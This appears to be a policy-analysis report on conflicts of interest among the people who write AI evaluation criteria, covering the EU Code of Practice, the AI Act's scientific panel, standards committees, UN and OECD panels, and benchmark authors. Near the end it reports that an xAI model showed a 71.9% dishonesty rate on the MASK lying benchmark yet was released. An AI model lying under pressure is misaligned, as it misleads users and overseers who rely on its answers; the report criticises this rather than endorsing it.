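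It is unclear whether the access changed the Code. Google and Microsoft used identical wording to ask that "large-scale, illegal discrimination" be moved from the risks that every developer must assess to a list of optional ones, and the third draft made that change. The identical wording is good evidence that the two companies coordinated, but weaker evidence that the workshops caused the change, because the companies also made the request in lobby papers to member states and the chairs may have had their own reasons for agreeing. Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying and relied partly on anonymous insiders, so its account of motives deserves more caution than its account of who could attend what.

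Complaints continued as the text neared completion. In late June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had given a small number of leading American companies privileged access at the end of the process. Late access gives a company more influence than early access because fewer people can respond to the resulting changes. This matters even if no chair had a tie to a developer, because testing the chairs' independence doesn't limit companies' access to the drafting.

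### The consultants

The Commission also hired a consortium of two consultancies, Wavestone and Intellera, and a Brussels think tank, the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), to support the drafting. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl found that all three had ties to developers.

Wavestone announced in 2023 that Microsoft had selected it to help French companies adopt Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. Wavestone won a Microsoft partner award at the end of 2024, when it was already working on the Code. Accenture, which bought Intellera in April 2024, describes itself as a key partner to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, among others. CEPS's corporate members included Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Corporate members pay between €15,000 and €30,000 a year before tax.

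Wavestone earns money when companies adopt Microsoft's AI, but a check that covers only clients would miss this tie, because Microsoft is Wavestone's partner and the French companies are its clients. An earlier press report said Wavestone had no developers of general-purpose models among its clients, which may be strictly true for the same reason.

How much this matters depends on what the consultants did. The AI Office's call describes the contractor's work as logistical and administrative, and gives "consolidating inputs" as an example. Insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that the consortium managed stakeholders, prepared meetings, and reviewed or summarised written comments that would feed into the drafting. Summarising comments is more than administrative work if the chairs rely on the summaries, because whoever decides that forty comments make the same point has some influence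 over the text. The chairs probably did rely on them, since there were 1,000 participants and only a few weeks between drafts. There is no evidence that the consultants slanted anything.

In June 2025, the two groups announced a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU bodies. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) quotes the tender's condition that firms must have no conflicting interests "which may negatively affect the contract performance." The complainants argue that a vested commercial interest is enough for the Commission to reject a bidder. But Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom they had consulted, told them that the Commission has wide discretion, that ties do not automatically amount to a conflict, and that the arrangement may be politically problematic without being illegal. He wanted to know whether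 the consortium had declared its ties, and whether the Commission had accepted them or checked for itself.

Those seem the right questions, but neither the Commission nor the consultants answered them at the time. Wavestone cited its customers' privacy, Intellera and CEPS did not reply, and Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reported the groups' statement that the Commission had not responded to their follow-up questions. Regnier's denial in April addressed access but not the contract.

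The Commission had faced similar criticism before, over a study on environmental and social factors in bank supervision. Agence Europe's *Commission should have been “more vigilant” in the ‘BlackRock’ case* reports the Ombudsman's finding that the Commission gave the contract to BlackRock, an asset manager, without enough guarantees against a conflict of interest. In both cases, having other business that the policy could affect was enough to raise the problem, even if the firm was not a lobbyist.

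### What the scientific panel does

The Code sets out what developers should do, and the AI Office has to decide whether they have done it. Article 68 of the AI Act provides for a scientific panel to help. According to the European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025), the panel alerts the AI Office to possible systemic risks, advises on which models to classify as posing them, and helps develop methods, including benchmarks, for evaluating what models can do. National authorities can also ask for its help.

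The panel advises on which models to classify as posing systemic risk and on the tests that supply the evidence for those classifications. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if it considers the model equally capable.

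The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which sets the panel's rules, requires a simple majority of members to support a formal warning, called a qualified alert. The AI Office then has two weeks from receiving the complete alert to decide whether to act on it or close it. If the member leading a task wants the Commission to demand information from a developer, at least a third of the panel must authorise the request, and the AI Office can still refuse it as unnecessary or disproportionate.

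The panel cannot impose a duty on a developer or veto one, which limits a biased member's influence in any single case. Its advice on evaluation methods may be more vulnerable to bias. A choice about how to score a benchmark may draw less attention than a vote on whether a named model is dangerous, but it can change a result by a factor of more than 20, as happened in the GPT-5.6 Sol case.

### The independence test

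The test mainly concerns current jobs and contracts. The regulation bars an expert from being "an employee" of a provider or "in a contractual relationship" with one during the two-year term. "Provider" is the EU's word for a developer, and here it covers both companies that supply AI systems and those that train general-purpose models.

The regulation's test for experts covers only ties "which could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity." The Commission's call for applicants omits this qualifier and applies the test from the date of application. Read literally, the call would exclude anyone with a paid chatbot subscription, since that is a contract with a provider. This cannot have been the intent, so the Commission has to decide which contracts matter.

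Neither document requires a cooling-off period. A person could leave a developer two days before applying, or join one the day after the term ends. The Commission requires people with recent ties to declare them on a standard form rather than excluding them.

| Interest | What an applicant must declare |
|---|---|
| Work | Jobs, consultancy, unpaid posts and legal representation in the past five years |
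| Governance | Part in an organisation's internal decisions, or a vote on a scientific advisory body, in the past five years |
| Research support | Grants and other support to the applicant or the applicant's research institution in the past five years |
| Investments | Current holdings above €10,000 in one company, or 5% or more of its votes |
| Intellectual property | Rights that the panel's work might affect |
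| Public positions | Expert opinions or testimony given for an organisation in the past five years, and posts representing interests in the field |
| Family | Known interests of a spouse, children or parents that could be seen as undermining independence |
| Anything else | Any other element that could be seen as undermining independence |

The form covers much more than the call for the Code's chairs did. It includes research support, which is useful because a professor with no personal tie to a company may run a laboratory that depends on the company's money. It also covers upcoming activities, so a member who has agreed to join a developer should report it before starting.

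The EU treats shares more leniently than jobs. An applicant with €50,000 of stock in a developer must declare it but is not automatically disqualified. Someone with €9,000 in each of ten AI companies holds €90,000 in total and exceeds neither limit in the investments row, though the final row would arguably cover these holdings. Anthropic's rule for the outsiders who review its Risk Reports is stricter on this point, since it allows them no financial interest in the company. The EU's declarations have the advantage of being public. The regulation requires the panel's secretariat, run jointly by the AI Office and the Commission's Joint Research Centre, to publish them with each member's name and CV.

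### Recusal and removal

A declared interest does not by itself disqualify anyone. Commission officials review each form and decide whether the interest "may compromise or be reasonably perceived to compromise" the person's independence. Officials can therefore act on a reasonable perception, without having to show that the interest has affected anyone's judgement. If they find a conflict, they can turn the applicant down or appoint the person with restrictions, such as exclusion from certain meetings, drafting work, discussions or votes.

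Each time the Commission assigns a task, it consults the panel's chair and again takes possible conflicts into account. The task may go to a lead expert, called a rapporteur, and two contributors. If the Commission appoints a panel member to evaluate a model on its behalf, it must check whether the appointment could compromise a panel task the member already has. If so, it must give that task to someone else.

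Recusals can make it harder for the panel to issue an alert. An alert needs a majority, which is 31 votes on a panel of 60. If ten members had to abstain because of ties to the developer concerned, and the majority were still based on all 60 members, the alert would need 31 of the remaining 50 votes, or 62%. Each recusal would then have the same effect as a vote against the alert, which would favour the developer with the most ties to the panel. The panel's rules of procedure could reduce this effect by providing for replacements or by counting only members entitled to vote.

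The Commission may dismiss a member who stops meeting the independence or confidentiality conditions, or choose a milder measure. If it dismisses a member, it draws a replacement from a reserve list of qualified applicants. Because the Commission also selects members and assesses their interests, the panel is better protected from developers' influence than from the Commission's. However, the Act forbids members to take instructions from anyone when carrying out their tasks.

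The Commission pays rapporteurs and contributors for tasks that the AI Office requests, and it reimburses travel. Developers therefore do not fund this work. However, members who prepare an alert on their own initiative receive nothing beyond any expenses, although independence from the AI Office matters most for that task.

### The Irish objection

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a rights organisation, warned against this approach before the rules existed. In its September 2024 letter, *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*, Kris Shrishak and Johnny Ryan asked the Commission to scrutinise every candidate. They argued that it was impossible to "actively manage" conflicts on the panel because AI companies had spent years funding think tanks and academics to influence regulators indirectly. They quoted David Michaels, a former head of American workplace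 safety regulation, who holds that a conflict of interest must be eliminated because it cannot be managed.

The letter also argues that a developer that dislikes a decision can challenge it in court by attacking the impartiality of the experts behind it, as a drug company successfully did in a case decided in March 2024. If that is right, weak screening is a risk for the AI Office as well as for the public, since the Office could lose a case it should have won because of a single overlooked tie.

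The regulation that the Commission adopted in March 2025 rules out conflicts from current employment and contracts, and it makes declarations public. For past jobs, grants, shares and family ties, it requires the secretariat to "identify and manage" potential conflicts, an approach the ICCL had said would not work. The Commission could not drop management altogether, because Article 68(4) of the Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the AI Office to "actively manage and prevent" potential conflicts. The ICCL quoted only the first half of that phrase. The Commission could still have prevented more conflicts, for instance by barring shares in developers or requiring a year's gap after working for one.

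The ICCL thought a stricter rule would have left enough experts, because the EU and its member states fund excellent academics. Yet the same letter quotes an American antitrust official who found it "increasingly rare to encounter a truly neutral academic expert", which is evidence against that view. Tech Policy Press' *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* argues the opposite, since the best people in the field often have research grants, testing contracts or policy work that connect them to industry. The article considers these ties acceptable if enough members have none and the panel is impartial as a group.

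Balance across a group is a decent safeguard when 60 people vote on an alert, but a much weaker one when three people draft an opinion and one of them leads the work. I think the ICCL's standard is too strict for the whole panel but about right for rapporteurs. The Commission could apply it to them without changing the regulation, because it already considers conflicts when it assigns tasks.

### Who got in

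The European Commission announced the panel on 1 June 2026 in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Applications had closed more than eight months earlier, in mid-September 2025, and candidates had to update their declarations before appointment to cover any changes since they applied. A university spokesman quoted in Metro.cz's *Dva univerzitní odborníci z Ostravy budou v panelu EU pro umělou inteligenci* put the number of applicants at over 1,000, or about 17 for each place. This gives some support to the ICCL's optimism, but it does not show how many applicants were both qualified and free of ties.

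At least four-fifths of the scientific panel's members must be nationals of the EU or of Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway. Each of those countries gets one to three members, provided it has a suitable applicant and the panel as a whole covers the necessary expertise. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page lists 49 members with these nationalities, one more than the minimum of 48, including at least one from every EU country. The other 11 are nationals of other countries, including two each from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom.

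These quotas spread seats across countries, not institutions. The University of Cambridge counts five current or former members of its Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence on the panel, including the chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. The five hold Irish, Italian, Spanish, Austrian and Finnish nationality, so each counts toward a different country's quota. Mantas Mazeika fills one of Lithuania's places but works for the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit (CAIS, 2026). None of these links is a tie to a developer, but they do bear on whether members share an outlook, which the screening does not measure.

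Most members work in academia, and the rest work in public-sector bodies, independent research or civil society. Some have worked for developers, including Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, who were both at OpenAI. Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, an organisation that has tested unreleased models for developers. The rules bar experts from being employed by a developer or holding a contract with one, but they allow an expert's employer to hold such contracts. The panel would have lost much of its practical knowledge of frontier testing if people with these backgrounds had been excluded. Their inclusion makes the public declarations important. The Commission publishes the declarations in a single file with the members' biographies, so readers can look up each person before deciding how far to rely on the panel's advice.

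Four of the Code's thirteen drafters are also on the panel: Yoshua Bengio, Markus Anderljung, Matthias Samwald and Céline Castets-Renard. They know well what the text was meant to achieve, but they may be slow to conclude that a criterion they wrote does not work. The declaration form mostly covers money, employment and advocacy, and has no specific entry for having written the rules under discussion.

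On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers lost control of models, how far people can still monitor what models do, and AI systems that improve themselves. Most people who understand those subjects well have dealt with a frontier developer.

### Outside evaluators under the Code

The panel advises the regulator, but most outside testing in the EU happens earlier, during a developer's assessment of its own model. The Code's safety chapter, published in July 2025, requires signatories to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test a model for systemic risks, alongside their own tests. Evaluators must have expertise in the risk, experience testing models, and suitable information security, and must agree to protect any commercially confidential information they need to see.

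None of these qualifications concerns payment, shares or past employment, so only the word "independent" rules out conflicts of interest. The AI Office recognised that this needed more work and held a workshop on it, which the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes. The confidentiality condition can even create dependence, as METR's agreement with OpenAI over GPT-5.6 Sol did.

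A developer does not need outside evaluators in two situations. One is when the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a model that has already been through the process. Roughly, this means that the developer foresees no materially different risk scenarios, the new model scores no higher on relevant light-weight benchmarks, and no known change in its design or abilities would be expected to raise the risk. This is a reasonable way to avoid repeating expensive tests for a minor update, but it means that the developer's own quick tests help determine whether anyone else tests the model thoroughly.

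The other situation is when the developer looks for qualified evaluators and fails to appoint any. The search must start early, and the Code gives the example of a public call open for 20 business days. If the search fails, the developer can go ahead, but must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. If a company offers evaluators two weeks of access, a low fee and a strict confidentiality agreement, and every competent organisation declines, the search has failed partly because of the company's own terms. The AI Office could object, because the Code requires adequate access, time and resources for evaluators, but the Office would have to find out what the company had offered.

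In the report they submit to the AI Office on each model, developers must either explain why they used no outside evaluators or justify their choice based on the evaluators' qualifications. The AI Office can therefore question a weak explanation, but it does not choose evaluators or approve them in advance.

Article 92 of the Act gives the Commission a stronger option. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, including members of the scientific panel, to do so. Developers hire evaluators by contract under the Code, and an individual with such a contract could not sit on the panel.

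## Who writes criteria in government institutes, standards committees and international bodies

People who write evaluation criteria often face looser checks on their ties to developers than members of the AI Act's scientific panel do. Government institutes apply general civil service rules, standards committees openly include company employees as members, and international panels mostly ask members to disclose their interests. These bodies write criteria for testing and judging AI systems, or summarise evidence that others use to write such criteria, but none of them sets capability thresholds for frontier models.

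### Government institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both test frontier models and publish guidance on testing. AISI belongs to Britain's science and technology department, and CAISI to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American measurement agency. Both needed people who understood frontier models and hired some from developers. AISI recruited Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to lead its research. Jade Leung, formerly of OpenAI, became its chief technology officer. In 2024, CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, made Paul Christiano, another former OpenAI researcher, its head of AI safety.

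The institutes also depend on developers for access. The American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 to receive major new models before and after release. The British government signed memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025 that cover security research, economic growth and the use of AI in public services, so the department that houses AISI also wants the companies' business. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services also backed the Alignment Project, a research fund that AISI launched in July 2025. The fund pays for research on making AI systems behave as intended, so it probably affects evaluation criteria less than access does.

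American conflict-of-interest rules cover testing AI models better than they cover writing the criteria. CAISI's staff are federal employees, and federal ethics regulations generally bar an employee from working on a matter if one of the parties is a company that employed them within the past year, unless the agency authorises it. This rule applies to someone who left OpenAI six months ago and is assigned to test an OpenAI model. It usually doesn't stop them from drafting general guidance on how to test language models, because no particular company is a party to that work. A separate criminal statute, section 208 of title 18 of the US Code, bars federal employees from working on matters that would directly affect their own finances. It can apply to rules aimed at a narrow industry, so owning shares in a developer may be a bigger obstacle to writing criteria than having recently worked there.

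AISI's staff are civil servants. The Civil Service Management Code requires them to declare shareholdings and business interests that they could further through their position, and the department can tell them to sell these. Other rules let the government delay or restrict some jobs officials take after leaving. Most declarations stay inside the department, so readers of its guidance cannot use them to judge the people who wrote it.

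Joint guidance can be even harder to trace to a person. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, published *Best Practice* in July 2026. The UK coordinates the group, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The guidance draws on the work of the network's members, but it names no individual authors and has no statement of interests. Its main starting point is NIST AI 800-2, American guidance on benchmark testing, for which the network cites only NIST as the author. NIST issued AI 800-2 as an initial public draft, so anyone, including developers, could comment.

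The network's bibliography gives some idea of who influenced its guidance. At least ten of the 27 references come from members' agencies, and Hanna Wallach of Microsoft Research co-wrote four others. Those four papers are about whether a test measures what it is meant to measure, a subject that gives Microsoft no obvious advantage. But readers have to work out such links themselves.

One piece of the network's advice may slightly favour developers, regardless of who wrote it. Because a hosting company may serve a weakened version of a model, the network advises evaluators to check that early results roughly match the developer's reported scores or other published evaluations, and to investigate large gaps. This is a sensible way to catch a broken setup, but evaluators may not look for mistakes when their score matches the developer's, so errors that produce a match are more likely to go unnoticed.

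### The committee behind the AI Act's standards

CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations, set up Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) in June 2021. Its members write standards for what the AI Act calls high-risk systems, such as those used in the workplace or critical infrastructure. The Act leaves much of the detail to these standards. For example, it requires the remaining risk from such a system to be "acceptable". Once the European Commission publishes a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows the standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers.

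People join JTC 21 through national standards bodies, which charge membership fees. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) describes how a company with offices in several countries can join several of these bodies and send people through each. National delegations vote on decisions of the whole committee. Four organisations representing small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and workers can take part but cannot vote.

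Companies pay for the employees they send, and other experts typically cover their own travel and hotels. The EU gives the four organisations grants. The European Commission told an inquiry by the European Ombudsman that these average €1.37 million a year for the consumer body and €366,000 for the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC). These sums cover all their work on standards, of which AI is only a part. The Commission cites an evaluation that found the grants offset most of the organisations' costs, while Corporate Europe Observatory considers the funding often insufficient. Both could be right, since a grant can pay for one expert who has to follow work that a large company divides among several.

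Nobody has published a full list of JTC 21's members, so Corporate Europe Observatory compiled its own. It searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, and added people whom others described as involved and a few from conference profiles and similar pages. Of the 143 people it identified, 54 (38%) came from companies, 24 from consultancies, 23 from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. Companies and consultancies together make up 55%, so industry has a majority only if consultants are counted as part of it. Counting them is reasonable when they have developer clients, but consultants do not have to declare publicly whose interests they represent.

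The sample also covers only part of the committee. The Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that more than 200 experts were involved, and ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives over 300. The table shows how far the true share could be from 55%, assuming everyone in the sample is a member and Corporate Europe Observatory classified them correctly.

| Size of JTC 21 | Lowest possible share from companies and consultancies | Highest possible share |
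|---|---|---|
| 143 | 55% | 55% |
| 200 | 39% | 68% |
| 300 | 26% | 78% |

Corporate Europe Observatory sees no reason to think that some groups report their membership more than others. That seems optimistic, because consultants, unlike civil servants, have a commercial reason to advertise their committee work. But a company might also prefer its employees to keep quiet, so the direction of any error is hard to guess.

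The other available count, a questionnaire that JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness sent to members in March 2025, gave the opposite result. According to the Commission, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. Yet in January 2025 the Commission had acknowledged to Corporate Europe Observatory that industry "still represents the majority of participants". Differences in who chose to answer could explain part of this discrepancy. The categories could explain more, because a self-employed consultant might count as independent in the questionnaire and as a consultancy in the LinkedIn sample. The Commission cannot settle the matter from its own records, because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert.

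Corporate Europe Observatory blames strict secrecy rules for the lack of information and quotes a code of conduct that commits participants to "revealing neither the identity nor the affiliation of other participants". The full clause, which the Commission quotes, applies only when someone uses information that is not in the official minutes, and it allows disclosure with consent, so it would not obviously prevent CEN and CENELEC from publishing a list of members and their employers.

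No known public rule requires a JTC 21 member to withdraw when a standard would bind the member's employer. Such a rule would be hard to apply, because these committees exist partly so that the companies that must follow a standard can help write it. The Commission has applied a stricter principle to its own review of the finished standards. It used the consultancy EY to assess earlier standards, but confirmed that EY, which has people on JTC 21, would not assess the AI standards. Commission staff will do that work.

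### The UN panel

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who summarise research for governments and set no rules. The panel can still influence criteria, because governments may rely on its account of which risks matter and how good the available tests are. The United Nations' *FAQ* reports that the members came from more than 2,600 applicants. The Secretary-General recommended them, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 for three-year terms.

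The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) requires candidates to fully disclose conflicts of interest when they are nominated, and members to keep doing so while they serve. Conflicts can include financial, professional and personal interests that may affect impartiality or independence. An earlier draft from the United Nations (2025) only encouraged disclosure, but it covered "actual, potential and perceived" conflicts. In the final text, governments made disclosure compulsory but dropped those three words, which leaves more room to argue that a tie does not count as a conflict.

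The resolution has no recusal clause and doesn't require anyone to publish the disclosures, although donors' contributions to the Panel must be public. The FAQ presents disclosure and members' service in a personal capacity as the safeguards for the Panel's independence, but outsiders can't take the disclosures into account unless they can see them.

In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke counts four panel members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies. The United Nations' *Panel Members* page shows that they work for Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce. It also lists a managing director at Sberbank, a Russian bank that develops language models, so at least five members work for developers. The EU's scientific panel bans current employees of developers and would exclude all five. The UN allows no more than two members from the same organisation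 or country, which prevents one company from filling the Panel but counts the five developers as unrelated organisations.

Oweke, who represented developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, also says that so much remains undecided because governments could not agree on detailed principles, so they adopted a vague resolution and left the Panel's leaders to work out its procedures. At the UN's climate and biodiversity panels, by contrast, a plenary of all member states decides on conflict-of-interest policies. The AI Panel's arrangement protects it from governments but also lets members write the rules for their own conflicts of interest.

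In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) found that the report contained no declarations of individual members' interests. The report named its funders, Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but gave no amounts or conditions. They do not claim that anyone has captured the Panel. They ask for published declarations and a standing committee with recusal rules, and point out that the European Medicines Agency already publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database. The article discloses that Dignum served on the UN advisory body that proposed the Panel.

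Tucker and colleagues also criticise the report's evidence. The Panel warns that developers conduct many of the safety assessments of their own systems, yet its claims about AI capabilities rely heavily on evidence from developers and organisations close to them. A recusal rule would not solve this, because even a member with no ties would have to use much of the same evidence.

Some governments worried more about ties to states than ties to companies. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest involving Russia's nominee. The Inquirer reports that the United States objected to the "nontransparent way" the UN chose the Panel. Publishing the declarations would not have fully satisfied either government, but it would have given both specific details to dispute.

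### The OECD's expert groups

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs advisory groups of AI experts. Governments and four bodies representing business, trade unions, civil society and internet engineers nominate the members. The OECD does not pay the experts for this work, and their groups cannot issue official guidance in its name. Most of the people GovAI and its partners invited to their survey on thresholds came from this network of experts.

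The OECD, unlike the UN, has a recusal clause, but it is weak. Members should avoid conflicts of interest and the appearance of them. If a conflict arises, they may recuse themselves from the discussion or appoint a temporary replacement. The secretariat and the group's co-chairs handle each case individually. The clause includes no rule on who decides if a member declines both options.

The replacement option also does not resolve the most common conflict, which comes from a member's employer. Suppose a group is discussing how developers should report test results, and one member works for a developer. If that member steps aside and sends a colleague, the employer still has the same interest in the outcome. A replacement would help if the conflict were personal, such as a family tie or private shares.

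The OECD expects experts to use their judgement without regard to the interests of whoever nominated them, yet it invites a business association to nominate some of them. Members may judge independently in practice, but a business nominee who argued against business might struggle to get nominated again, since the OECD reviews participation every year and asks the nominating bodies for recommendations.

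### A working group with no public members

NTI, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, and Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation that works on AI safety, jointly run the most closed of these groups. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* describes the participants as people affiliated with organisations that develop or conduct biological capability evaluations in China, the EU, the UK and the US. Membership is by invitation, and NTI does not publish the list of members.

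The group plans to write evaluation criteria but will not judge individual models or companies' safety policies. Its planned products include a shared template for reporting results and a classification of biological evaluations. It will also specify what further evidence or expert review someone needs before using a test result to make a decision about safeguards or release. NTI says in its launch notice that the group will also examine how "thresholds for action" affect the use of results. The intended readers include developers and governments.

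NTI says it limits attribution to encourage candour. Under the Chatham House Rule, which stops participants from attributing remarks to one another, evaluators can discuss the weaknesses of published methods without having the criticism attributed to them or their employers. This is a good reason to keep remarks anonymous, especially for someone who depends on a developer for access. NTI gives no separate reason for withholding the list of members. One possible reason is that Chinese and American experts could face political trouble for meeting each other.

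NTI's description of the group contains no conflict-of-interest rule. Developers run biological evaluations of their own models, so their staff could qualify as participants, and readers cannot tell how many do. SecureBio, the only named technical adviser, has assessed several models before release, including GPT-5.6 Sol. That work gives it useful experience, but also a stake in which methods become standard.

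Participants in the group may discuss only information that is already lawfully public, so a developer cannot influence the group with private data that nobody else can check. Outsiders will be able to examine the published guidance on its merits, but they will find it harder to notice what the group left out, such as a test that every participating company would have found expensive.

### Whether balance can replace independence

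JTC 21 and the OECD groups accept members with commercial interests and try to balance them with other members, hoping that opposing biases will partly cancel out. The best test of this approach so far comes from a dispute at JTC 21 over ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI.

According to an expert who sat on both committees, large American technology companies pushed to use this standard to meet the AI Act's quality management requirement. A Microsoft employee had edited it at the international level and was also JTC 21's editor for the corresponding work. International AI standards used a definition of risk that centred on the organisation, which could have let a company weigh harm to people's rights against its own profit. The expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that nobody challenged this definition in the international committee, where industry is more dominant,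 though people did at JTC 21.

This supports mixed membership, since the more diverse committee caught a problem the other had missed. But the dispute delayed the work by more than a year, and the law also supported the objectors' position. The Commission, whose officials observe JTC 21 without a vote, separately judged the standard unsuitable because its concept of risk did not match the Act's. Without that outside check, the result might have depended on which side could afford to keep attending.

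Membership counts don't show how many people take part in the work. An officer on one national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about 20 people follow the work in practice and at most five write the standards. Most of the experts the Ada Lovelace Institute consulted saw prohibitive barriers to civil society's participation in JTC 21, including the time required. Still, an organisation for small businesses leads the working group on risk and quality management, and ETUC leads the inclusiveness group. But small businesses also have to comply with the standards, so their presence offsets the influence of large companies better than that of industry as a whole.

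Balance can also look better than it is if organisers measure it by the wrong category. Another expert recalled a meeting where people from seven countries made similar points and turned out to share a line manager. A count by country would hide their shared employer. The expert was anonymous and the case may be unusual, but readers could not identify it from JTC 21's records, which list the country and omit the employer.

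Small drafting groups weaken the protection further, as they do on the EU's scientific panel. Five of the UN Panel's 40 members work for developers. If the Panel chose five members at random to draft a brief, developer employees would form a majority less than 1% of the time, but about half of such groups would include at least one. Real drafting groups are not chosen at random, and a researcher at a developer is an obvious choice for a brief on what frontier models can do.

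Balanced membership can therefore make up for some individual ties, but only if members disclose those ties and someone checks who does the drafting. Disclosure to a secretariat may be enough to choose a balanced group, but outsiders need more than that to trust the choice. The InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest* warns that allegations of conflict can undermine a report no matter how competent its authors are.

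Another remedy is to change who runs the drafting. The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* reports a proposal for a "twin track" in which the Commission could preside over the drafting of technical standards for digital laws. Companies could still contribute their knowledge but would have less control over the text. The Commission would also have to take responsibility for technical choices that it says it has no power to make under the current system.

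## Disclosure of developer ties by benchmark authors

People who don't sit on a committee can also shape evaluation criteria by building a benchmark that a developer later adopts. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Most authors publish benchmarks to compare models, but a benchmark becomes a governance criterion when a developer names it in a safety framework and sets a score that a model must stay below before release. The developer chooses that limit, but the score depends on what the benchmark's authors decided to count as a dangerous or dishonest answer.

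### xAI's pass marks

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the developer of the Grok models, is the clearest example. In METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, it and another developer, Magic, stand out for how heavily they rely on numerical benchmarks.

xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025), from February of that year, listed example pass marks next to named benchmarks. For the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which covers practical laboratory work with viruses, the example was 15%. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, and the best language models already scored 35.4%. To pass, Grok would have had to do worse than both, presumably by declining to answer.

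In its framework of 30 December 2025, xAI (2025) set two firm conditions for deployment. The model had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. It also had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry queries on an internal benchmark that xAI developed with SecureBio. xAI named VCT and three other benchmarks of dangerous knowledge or skill (WMDP, BioLP-bench and Cybench), but gave no pass marks for them.

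A rule that requires a MASK score below 50% depends on what MASK's authors count as a lie, although it looks objective because anyone can check the score against the limit. A model that lied in 49 cases out of 100 would pass. The SecureBio benchmark is harder to assess from outside because it is internal and xAI describes the collaboration without stating whether SecureBio was paid.

xAI wrote the December framework to comply with SB 53, the California law that holds developers to their own frameworks. The MASK pass mark may therefore have had some legal force, although no legislator or official had chosen the benchmark.

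xAI had already released a model that missed the pass mark in 2025. According to the LessWrong post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, xAI announced Grok Code Fast 1 a week after publishing the August version of its framework, which had the same 50% limit. The model's dishonesty rate was 71.9%, but xAI argued that this was not a serious concern because it expected people to use the model for coding, not as a general assistant. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) also criticised xAI's framework for leaving unclear what mitigation should follow a threshold breach.

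The current framework, in force since 30 June 2026, names no benchmarks and gives no pass marks. xAI (2026) commits to "public and internal benchmarks", unspecified risk tiers and an overall judgement based on all the evidence. This makes it easier to replace an outdated test, but outsiders can no longer look up who wrote the tests and what ties those authors have to xAI. The previously named benchmarks may still matter in practice. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), from April, reports using a modified version of MASK.

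### How OpenAI's role in FrontierMath came out

The best-documented case of a hidden tie is FrontierMath, a benchmark of original and very difficult mathematics problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, built it with more than 60 mathematicians. FrontierMath measures mathematical ability rather than a specific danger, but a developer could have the same kind of hidden tie to a benchmark it uses as a safety criterion.

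The technology investor Nat Friedman funded a pilot of the FrontierMath benchmark, and OpenAI then commissioned 300 problems. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* gives the terms. OpenAI owns the problems and has access to the questions and solutions, except for a held-out set. Epoch can test any company's model on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement publicly.

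Epoch told only some of the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, and it did not name the company. It also had contributors sign non-disclosure agreements and avoid emailing about the problems, to prevent leaks. A contractor later complained about this in the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, and wrote that most people seemed to expect that the questions and answers would stay private and that only Epoch would run the benchmark.

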